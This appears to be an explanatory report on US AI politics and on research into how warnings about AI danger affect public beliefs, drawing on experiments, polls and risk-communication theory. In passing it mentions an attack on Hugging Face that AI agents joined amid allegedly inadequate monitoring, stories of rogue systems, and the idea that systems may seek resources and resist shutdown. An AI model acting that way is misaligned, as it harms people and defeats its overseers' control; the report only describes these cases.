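Neither party's leaders settled on a new policy in the weeks after the election. Days after the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that built data centers abroad. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wanted his party's new majority to make protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek discussion that Democrats did not yet have strong answers to workers' fears about AI. He also said that banning data centers nationally would be a mistake because some regions want the investment.

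Industry groups became more conciliatory. According to WOWO, Infrastructure for America, which represents data center companies, announced a voluntary pledge on openness, local investment and avoiding extra strain on power and water supplies. The pledge addresses most of the complaints people raised in surveys, but companies can ignore it.

Local opponents kept organising. The group Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures for a 2027 ballot measure that would amend the state constitution to prohibit data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts. It also asked legislators for a 12-month moratorium in the meantime. Communities in Arkansas and North Dakota had scheduled votes on data centers for 1 and 15 December. Opponents have a better chance of changing data center rules through town and state ballots, because a federal law would have to get past both the Senate and Trump.

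## Do warnings about AI danger change what people believe?

People who have just read a warning about AI tend to rate the danger higher, though the increase is usually modest. The largest experiments found no consistent sign that warnings make people care less about the harms AI already causes. These experiments did not measure whether warnings also make people hostile to AI researchers, so this remains unknown.

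### Why polls and article counts cannot show a cause

Concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, as news about AI multiplied and became more alarming. The coverage may have made people more worried, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both changes. Editors may also have been following their readers, a possibility that McCombs and Shaw acknowledged in their study. People also choose their own news, so if readers of alarming articles are more worried than others, they may have been worried before they read them.

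The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to make people aware of extinction risk, found that 7 percent of Americans were aware of the risk from AI in early 2023 and 12 percent a few months later. Its later post, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of stories about rogue systems caused the rise, though its writer calls this a personal feeling. These figures cannot separate the effect of new AI systems from the effect of news about them.

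A randomised message test can show whether a warning about AI danger changes what people believe. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, show each group a different text or video, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Usually one group, the control group, sees nothing. If the groups are large, random assignment makes them similar in age, party and existing fears, so a difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the message. The test cannot show how many people would have chosen to read or watch the message themselves.

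Many tests of AI warnings have no control group and compare the same people's answers before and after they read a warning. A change in their answers may come from the warning, from answering the question a second time, or from guessing what the researchers hope to find.

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line and responds to it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

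This distraction argument has three premises. The first is that extinction takes up a large share of the attention that AI receives. The second is that attention is limited, so grant money or a minister's time spent on extinction is not available for anything else. The third is that this attention is taken from present harms, such as biased software and deepfakes, rather than from unrelated subjects. If all three are true, people whom AI is already harming get less help than they otherwise would.

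Limited attention could affect individuals, who might worry less about deepfakes after reading about extinction, or institutions, which might fund one kind of work instead of another. Experiments on readers can test only the effect on individuals.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was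 capable of causing, how likely it was within ten years, or how large the impact would be, depending on the experiment.

The table shows the average effect of the catastrophe headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would look true by chance, so they also reported adjusted P values, which are stricter.

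| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
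| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the distraction argument were true of individuals, the last seven rows would be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. On its own, that row would give the argument some support, but the June experiment did not reproduce the result. The June result deserves more weight because the experiment was larger and each person rated every statement about immediate harms, whereas in May each person rated only one, picked at random. People rated immediate harms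 as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

The method has a weakness as a test of whether risks compete for attention, because a respondent can rate both extinction and deepfakes 8 out of 10, while a regulator with one budget has to choose. Hoes described the result carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

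The evidence on institutions is weaker. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, since attention to those harms did not fall, and in some cases grew, as such talk increased. That rules out the strongest claim, that present harms have dropped off the agenda. But attention to them might have grown faster without competition from warnings such as the 2023 statement on extinction, and there is no way to test that.

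A warning about extinction may prompt some people to bring up the problems it supposedly distracts from. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, polled Americans about the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction warning. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36 percent of those who disagreed with the statement, or about 11 percent of everyone polled, said that other priorities were more important. The poll was not an experiment, so this evidence is only suggestive.

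### How far do warnings move people?

Advocates of caution about AI have run many of the other tests, and they have an interest in finding that warnings work. *Paper Summary* describes the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, which consisted of ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch adults each. After reading an article or watching a video, between 26 and 64 percent of participants showed more awareness of extinction risk from AI, depending on the item. The study treated a fall in someone's estimate the same as no change, so random changes in people's answers would have added to the apparent successes. The follow-up, *AI x-risk in the news*, added a scale of concern from 0 to 10 but again questioned people before and after they saw the material.

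Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Seventy-nine percent then said they had become more concerned, and 21 percent said they had become much more concerned. Asking people whether a text has changed their minds tends to encourage them to say yes, so these figures are probably too high.

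A bigger shift came from an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares survey answers that 89 people gave before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20 percent lowered it. People who attend such an event are unusual, and with 89 participants, each subgroup must have been small.

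The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible, because someone who has already heard an argument has less to learn from it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts' concern rose slightly after they read articles on safety, but too little to attribute to the reading.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* (x-risk is short for existential risk) describes a controlled experiment with 1,200 Americans that Johanna ran for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Lightspeed Grants, which finances work on long-term risks to humanity, paid for much of it. Three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A control group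 gave its views without reading an article. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk most, although readers found it less credible. Each tone had only one article, so something other than tone may explain part of the difference. Johanna also advised caution about the results because the study had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

In that experiment, 9 percent of people who read the frightening article rated the risk as 7, or extremely high, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The article therefore led about seven more people in every 100 to choose the highest rating, while 91 still chose a lower one. If the four groups were the same size, those percentages represent roughly 27 people who read the article and 6 in the control group.

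Hoes and Gilardi's average increase of 0.25 on a five-point scale does not show how many readers changed their views. Out of every 100 readers, 25 could have moved from 3 to 4 while the other 75 stayed where they were, or 40 could have moved up a point while 15 moved down. The difference matters to anyone worried about the few readers who react most strongly.

Stories about individuals seem to move people more than statistics. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased face recognition, deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Every story raised concern, but those about one identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those that gave numbers. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the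 only one not based on a real news report, so a story need not be true to be effective. A commenter on the post argued that raising concern is a poor goal unless people also come to understand something true.

The wording used to describe AI systems seems to matter less than the content. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages of published articles about AI. Some versions described AI systems as if they were people, for example by saying that they "think", while others described the same systems as software that companies use. Among the 718 people in these groups who passed a reading test, the difference in wording had little or no effect on their opinions.

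Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet about catastrophic risks, and some of their views changed a good deal. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were about 147,000 times more likely if people's view of AI's effect on society had worsened than if it had not changed, and 37 times more likely if they had lost confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, the result for loss of control was inconclusive. The questions about control and testing were different before and after the reading, so the finding on testing may partly reflect that change. Public agencies in the United States and South Korea paid for the study and had no obvious stake in whether warnings work.

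### Fear, and something to do about it

In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. In an influential model from 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people first judge whether a threat is serious and whether it could affect them. If so, they consider whether anything would reduce the danger and whether they are able to do it. Those who believe they can reduce the danger try to do so, while the others try to control their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

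In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments, many of them about health, on 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who received one scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. They worked better when the message explained what people could do, and when it recommended a one-time action, such as a screening test, rather than a lasting habit. The team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, so warnings that offer no remedy seem to be less effective but not counterproductive.

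*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues nearly the opposite about AI. It claims that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public will dismiss a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and one co-author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. The team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst.

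The ranking is useful to a campaigner with room for one slogan, but it doesn't show that people dismissed the extinction messages, because nobody compared people's beliefs before and after the messages or with those of a control group. A message can persuade people and still rank below one they find more compelling. The ranking was also less uniform than the abstract's "across all demographics" implies, since adults under 25 put extinction fourth of the six themes. The Oxford experiment is better evidence on whether frightening articles raise people's estimates of the danger, and it suggests that they do.

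The same experiment partly supports the idea that fear needs a remedy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it most, seemingly because readers thought regulation would work, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Support for a six-month pause in development was more closely tied to fear, and the frightening article increased it most.

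Evidence from health campaigns is probably a better guide to the direction of the effect of AI warnings than to its size. A person who fears measles can get vaccinated that week and be protected whatever other people do, but writing to a senator about AI achieves nothing unless many others join in and Congress agrees. Doctors also mostly agree about measles, whereas people who hear that AI may kill everyone will soon hear someone prominent say it won't.

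Health studies are even less useful for judging whether warnings cause hostility. Researchers count an advertisement as a success if it persuades a man to stop smoking, even if it also makes him hate the people who work for tobacco companies. Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear appeals do not backfire therefore does not rule out that warnings about AI make readers more hostile to the people who build it.

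### Who gives the warning

Company leaders' warnings seem to persuade some people and not others. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious looked for a persuasive case for safety rules by running dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. Its summary does not name a client. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in July heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the references to the three men with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of, and both groups found the danger more plausible.

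A real incident may well be more convincing than a chief executive, but this comparison cannot prove it because the firm also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, for example, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates of regulation may not need to convince people that there is a risk of extinction.

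Testing whether the speaker affects how people respond to a warning would require attributing the same words to different speakers. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that wants AI companies to be liable for harm, instead showed voters quotations from prominent people without their names, according to its report *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with the investor Marc Andreessen. That shows which words people liked, but it can't show the effect of knowing who said them. Walter and colleagues found low ratings for AI scientists, which suggests that a warning from one might persuade fewer people than the same warning from a climate scientist, though they did not test this.

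Party leaders may matter more than scientists. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports on a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, in which people's beliefs about whom AI would help or harm economically tended to match their party loyalties. Similarly, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found more support for rules on what AI systems may produce among Green voters in Germany and Democrats in the United States than among other parties' voters. Surveys can't show whether voters are copying their parties or chose parties that already shared their views.

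Experiments on party cues, in which researchers tell some people where a party stands, could indicate how much Trump's claim that fears of AI are "a HOAX" moved Republicans, but most of them concern other policies. Tappin and Hewitt noted that perhaps hundreds of these experiments had shown that party cues influence opinions, but that researchers knew little about how long the influence lasts. Tappin and Mckay (2026) wrote in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that its strength varies dramatically with context. In *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, Rasmus Skytte used party cues from real news coverage, which usually contains more information about the policy than an artificial test does, and found that most people barely changed their views. There is also evidence that voters follow their party less when they learn that lobbyists or donors shaped its position,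 and in 2026 the two AI networks' spending gave voters in both parties reason to suspect this. Trump's claim might therefore have moved many Republicans or very few.

### What the experiments did not measure

Most of these tests exposed people to one text and questioned them immediately afterwards. A quarter-point rise in how dangerous they rate AI may fade within days, though hearing similar warnings every day for a year may change beliefs much more. The experiments could also understate the effect of warnings because the control groups had already heard plenty of them.

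Stated beliefs are also a poor guide to what people will do. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A warning could considerably increase the share of voters who think extinction is likely without changing many votes. Hoes and Gilardi did record whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a measure of behavior, but their article focuses on the ratings.

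None of these researchers reported measuring anger at AI researchers or support for violence against them. Hoes and Gilardi asked about feelings towards AI, not towards the people who build it. Johanna asked about emotions while reading and reported on fear and hope. Hou and colleagues came closest by describing harmful incidents and having people rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. The Doomsday packet seems not to have changed where developers ranked, but a ranking can stay the same while people become angrier at all three.

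An ordinary survey experiment could not detect an effect as rare as violence. If a warning pushed one reader in 100,000 towards an attack, and all 10,800 of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had read it, there would be about a one in ten chance that the sample included such a person, who would be unlikely to admit it on a questionnaire. Milder hostility would be much easier to measure. Political scientists already ask Americans whether violence against politicians is ever justified, and any of these experiments could ask the same question about AI researchers and executives.

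## What have researchers written about explaining technical risk to non-specialists?

Researchers who study risk communication mostly examine whether people understand a danger well enough to make a decision about it, while message tests measure whether a warning persuades them. The best-established work concerns older hazards, such as nuclear power, radon gas and climate change, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

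### Why some risks frighten people more than others

Engineers usually calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By that calculation, a machine that kills one person every year is as risky as one with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 1,000 people, but most people do not see the two as equal.

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described studies in which he and his colleagues had people rate hazards on how risky they were and on other qualities, such as how new they were. These qualities fell mostly into two groups, one of which Slovic called dread. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a later review, dread includes fearing a hazard, being unable to control it, not having chosen it, thinking it could kill many people at once, and considering it unfair or a threat to future generations.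 The other group describes how unknown a hazard is, meaning how new it is, how hard it is to observe and how slowly it causes harm.

Dread affected people's risk ratings more than death counts did. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first. Lay people's estimates of yearly deaths were roughly in line with the technical figures. They knew that cars killed more people, but they considered more than deaths when judging risk.

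A much larger study supports the finding on dread better than the one on unfamiliarity. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks on nine qualities, whereas earlier studies had covered a few hundred risks at most. Those qualities explained about 82 percent of the differences in average riskiness ratings between hazards. Dread stood out clearly, but being new or unknown formed a less distinct second dimension than Slovic's account predicts. Because the ratings are averages, they show which hazards worry a population but not which people worry most.

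### Where AI falls on Slovic's two dimensions

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of a new hazard that people feel unable to control. That would put it high on both dimensions, but the description comes from theory, not ratings of AI. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* points out that people may not see AI as a hazard at all. Many Americans who use chatbots probably think of them as a convenience.

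How AI rates on dread and unfamiliarity depends on which danger people have in mind. Loss of control has almost every quality that makes a risk dreaded, since nobody outside the companies chose it, it could be catastrophic, and by definition nobody could correct it. It is also unfamiliar and hard to observe. A chatbot that gives bad advice rates low on both because the user chose to ask and can close the window. A data center falls in between. Its neighbours may not have chosen it and may feel that the benefits go to others, but they don't expect it to kill thousands of people.

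People can also dread an outcome they think is unlikely. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread but rate as relatively improbable. Someone may feel the same way about extinction by AI, so a poll about worry and a poll about likelihood can give very different impressions of the same person.

Between 2024 and 2026, the share of American adults using chatbots rose from about a third to about half, while the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed almost the same. If unfamiliarity were a large part of the fear, wider use should have calmed people. Bad news may have cancelled out the effect of familiarity, but these figures don't support the hope that people will stop worrying once they have tried chatbots.

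People also weigh risks against benefits. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared how members of the public and academic AI experts judged the overall value of AI. The public gave risks about half as much weight as benefits, and the experts gave them about a third as much weight as benefits. An explanation that covers only the dangers therefore leaves out the benefits, which seem to matter more to both groups.

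### How a danger grows or shrinks as people pass it on

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why events that experts consider minor can have enormous consequences. Their main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Such consequences often depend less on injuries than on whether people think the institutions in charge were competent and on whom they can blame.

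Kasperson and colleagues borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory. Information about a hazard passes through "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each station ignores some of what it receives, strengthens or weakens the rest, adds its own interpretation and passes on a new message. People then discuss the message, decide what it means for them and perhaps act. Their actions have further effects, such as lower house prices, new regulations and hostility toward other technologies. Kasperson's group also listed protests, sabotage and terrorism, so their account is unusually relevant to the events of 2026.

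In this account, scientists shape the message before any journalist sees it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide when the public was very worried about contaminated food and water. The agency focused on those two sources of exposure, although it knew that leaded gasoline was also a significant one. The public therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

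Kasperson and colleagues also distinguished the facts in a message from the conclusions drawn from them, the values used to judge those conclusions, and the symbols attached to them. They thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to change a message. In the coverage of Hugging Face, the number of agents that joined the attack is a fact, and the claim that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate is a conclusion. A reader could check both of these, but not the word "rogue", which works mainly as a symbol.

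The same process can also make people worry too little. Kasperson and colleagues gave radon in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of well-documented dangers that attracted little public concern. They nevertheless denied that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. This is hard to reconcile with their examples, because calling the response to radon too weak requires an estimate of how dangerous radon is. Claiming that the public overreacts or underreacts to AI also requires such an estimate, and there is no agreed one for loss of control.

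They called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework", but later research supports parts of it. *Social amplification of risk* examined 128 hazard events and found that public perceptions and media coverage substantially shaped the social and economic consequences. The amount of amplification also varied systematically with the nature of the hazard, so press coverage alone did not determine which events became important.

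Jagiello and Hills (2018) studied how messages change as people pass them on. They gave people balanced information about a topic that either did or did not inspire dread, and had each person write a message for the next in a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially on the dreaded topic. Showing people the original balanced information again did not undo the change. If warnings about AI change in the same way, a careful explanation published after a frightening story has spread may come too late for many people.

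### Finding out what people already think

In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology), Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff criticise scientists who blame the public's ignorance when their explanations fail. Scientists learn to write for colleagues who share their assumptions, they rarely get direct feedback from the public, and most know only one of the subjects a person needs to understand to make a decision. Morgan and Fischhoff think the decisions people face should determine the topic of risk communication, whereas in a classroom the teacher chooses it.

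Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including M. Granger Morgan, developed an alternative about 30 years earlier. Their five-step method is based on mental models, which are people's ideas of how things work. *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the aim as telling people what they need to know but do not already know.

1. Researchers ask members of the audience what they are trying to decide, then ask scientists what they know that bears on those decisions.
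2. They draw the relevant science as an influence diagram, in which arrows connect each factor to the things it affects. This is the expert model.
3. They interview members of the audience with open questions and record how people explain the subject in their own words.
4. They compare the interviews with the diagram, adding factors that the experts missed and noting where people's ideas have gaps or errors.
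5. They write a message that fills the gaps, test it on people like its intended readers, and revise it.

In the simplest test, people say whatever comes to mind as they read. This can show that a passage is unclear, has the wrong tone or omits something readers were looking for. Some versions of the method add a survey after the interviews to find out how common each misconception is.

Morgan and Fischhoff say the interviews almost always produce surprises. People with radon in their homes assumed that it was a lasting contaminant, like toxic waste, when they could fix the problem fairly easily. A leaflet that only stressed the danger would probably have left them frightened of something they believed they could not change. Sometimes it is the experts who lack information. When researchers in Kenya studied why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for chicken carcasses, the experts had not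 known that consumers avoided the treated meat because they feared the chemicals.

Someone explaining loss of control could start with a diagram showing how the goals developers reward, a system's abilities, its access to computers or money, and the quality of monitoring each affect the chance of harm. Interviews would then show which of these factors people already understood. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who mentioned "Terminator", might imagine a machine that hates people. If many others did too, the most useful thing to tell them might be that a system can do harm while pursuing a goal its makers specified badly. But only interviews could show whether this misconception is common or whether people laugh at the film and worry about something else.

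The method is harder to use for AI than for radon, partly because experts don't agree on the diagram. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that AI experts fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the term for Yudkowsky and Soares's point that almost any goal would lead a system to seek resources and resist being switched off. A fair explanation might need two expert models and a clear account of where they differ, which is probably the most important adaptation that AI requires. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014) discuss adapting the method for emerging technologies in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*.

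It is also less clear with AI than with radon what decision an explanation should help people make. Homeowners mainly decide whether to test for radon. With AI, voters choose candidates, parents decide whether their children may use chatbots, and students choose careers, and each decision requires different information. According to one of the replies to Morgan and Fischhoff published in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of Science Communication?*, scientists have the most difficulty when their findings conflict with strongly held mental models, as climate change findings do for many people.

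Good communication also needs an institution that will pay for it. Morgan and Fischhoff write that the US Food and Drug Administration set up the basis of a risk communication programme in 2003 but later disbanded the support staff, and that its advisory committee had not met since 2018. They suspect that this weakened the agency's messages during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Putting uncertainty into words and numbers

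Scientists often express probabilities with words such as "likely", which readers often misunderstand. The best evidence concerns the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. It gives each phrase a fixed meaning but usually puts the definitions in a separate appendix, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma in SciDev.Net.

| Intended probability (%) | IPCC phrase |
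|---|---|
| Below 1 | Exceptionally unlikely |
| Below 10 | Very unlikely |
| Below 33 | Unlikely |
| 33 to 66 | About as likely as not |
| Above 66 | Likely |
| Above 90 | Very likely |
| Above 99 | Virtually certain |

The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people interpret these phrases, first with students and other members of one university community, then with a nationally representative sample of Americans. In 2014 they published results from more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. In each study, people's interpretations were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Members of the public took "very unlikely" to mean a 41 percent chance on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

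Misreading a phrase such as "very unlikely" can change the meaning of a scientific conclusion. In 2007 the IPCC wrote that it was "very unlikely" that natural variability within the climate system alone had caused the climate changes of the seven centuries before 1950, meaning that this explanation had less than a 10 percent chance of being right. A reader who took the phrase to mean 41 percent would conclude that scientists were almost evenly split.

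In the 2014 study, 27 percent of people interpreted the phrases as the panel intended, and only 40 percent did when the text also gave the numerical probabilities, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The American study found that people's interpretations were related to their politics and their views on climate change. AI has become a more partisan issue in the United States, so Democrats and Republicans may now interpret words such as "unlikely" differently when they read about it.

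Word choice can also affect trust. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex study of more than 4,000 people in Britain. The study found that certain words used by the UN's climate panel made people think scientists were "divided" or their predictions were "extreme or implausible".

Many scientists fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, using texts that resembled news articles on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Some texts gave a number alone, some added a numerical range, and others described the uncertainty in words. Stating a range reduced trust only slightly. People's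 existing opinions affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

In two later studies, described in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, merely stating that uncertainty existed reduced people's trust in the information more than giving a range did. Only one of the two studies found that vague wording also reduced trust in the source. The researchers advise against replacing a measured range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

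These experiments tested statistics for which someone could calculate a range, such as the number of migrants. They support giving ranges for measured quantities in AI, such as test scores or electricity use. They are much weaker evidence about the probability of extinction, for which a range would mostly describe how much people disagree.

### How AI researchers have chosen to explain the danger

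Researchers have tried very different ways of explaining severe AI risk. The shortest was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which the center said was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. Its brevity helped attract a mixed list of signers, but it did not explain why experts were worried. In Kasperson's terms, it passed on a conclusion and a prestigious source with very few facts.

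The Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose the opposite approach. Its 2024 communications strategy, written by Gretta Duleba, aimed to persuade the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI worldwide. The institute's main audience was policymakers, but it thought it also had to reach their advisers and the public. Duleba argued that people can tell when someone is manipulating them, so the institute would say bluntly what it believed instead of what seemed politically acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares did this in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

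The institute's bluntness lets readers see what it believes and wants, and argue with it. A writer who believes that AI will probably kill everyone but talks only about privacy is arguably being dishonest. But the confidence of the title may mislead people about how many experts agree, and someone who rejects the conclusion may also reject better-supported points about systems learning the wrong goals. Trippenbach and colleagues object that warnings centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people cannot easily connect the danger to their own lives. The institute could reply that it mainly wants to change government policy. Other groups had also been issuing similar warnings for years, so the lack of mass mobilisation isn't entirely due to the 2024 strategy.

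The *International AI Safety Report 2026* aims to convey separately how strong the evidence is for each risk. This lets a reader worry about fraud without accepting a prediction about superintelligence. It also makes it easier for experts with different views to agree on a text.

The main drawbacks are length and age. Few voters will read a long report for governments, and journalists who summarise it may remove the qualifications. The evidence also predates the attack on Hugging Face. Careful grading carries a political risk as well. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2025 that demanding strong evidence before regulating can delay action, especially when companies control much of the information that researchers need. They were criticising how politicians use such standards more than grading itself.

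Other researchers give a probability of catastrophe, often called "p(doom)" in the field. A number is easy to remember and harder to misread than "unlikely". But the estimates vary widely. Hubinger's was "above 10 percent" and Williams's was 70 percent, and both work for leading AI companies. In a large 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, led by Katja Grace, the median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and 10 percent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the result suggests that the wording strongly influenced the answers.

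Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that policymakers should not rely on these probabilities. They consider three ways of estimating them.

- An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents. Nobody has a record of comparable extinctions to count.
- Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using physical theory and the frequency of smaller impacts. No similar theory links today's AI systems to human extinction.
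- A forecaster can offer a personal judgement. Researchers can check a forecaster's record on elections, but that record says little about skill at predicting an extremely rare event.

Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed to disagreement between forecasters. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, gave 0.38 percent. They worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look like a measurement, and they prefer policies that would be sensible whether the risk is high or low.

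The blogger Scott Alexander had defended such numbers earlier in 2024. He argued that a probability is a clear way of stating how strongly someone believes something, and that people who refuse to give one will use a vaguer word for the same belief. Budescu's results support this, since a reader who sees "small chance" may imagine anything from 1 to 40 percent. But stating a belief clearly doesn't make it reliable. Writing "Hubinger believes the chance is above 10 percent" instead of "Scientists say there is a 10 percent chance" avoids most of the problem because it presents the figure as one person's opinion.

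### What AI researchers think of the public

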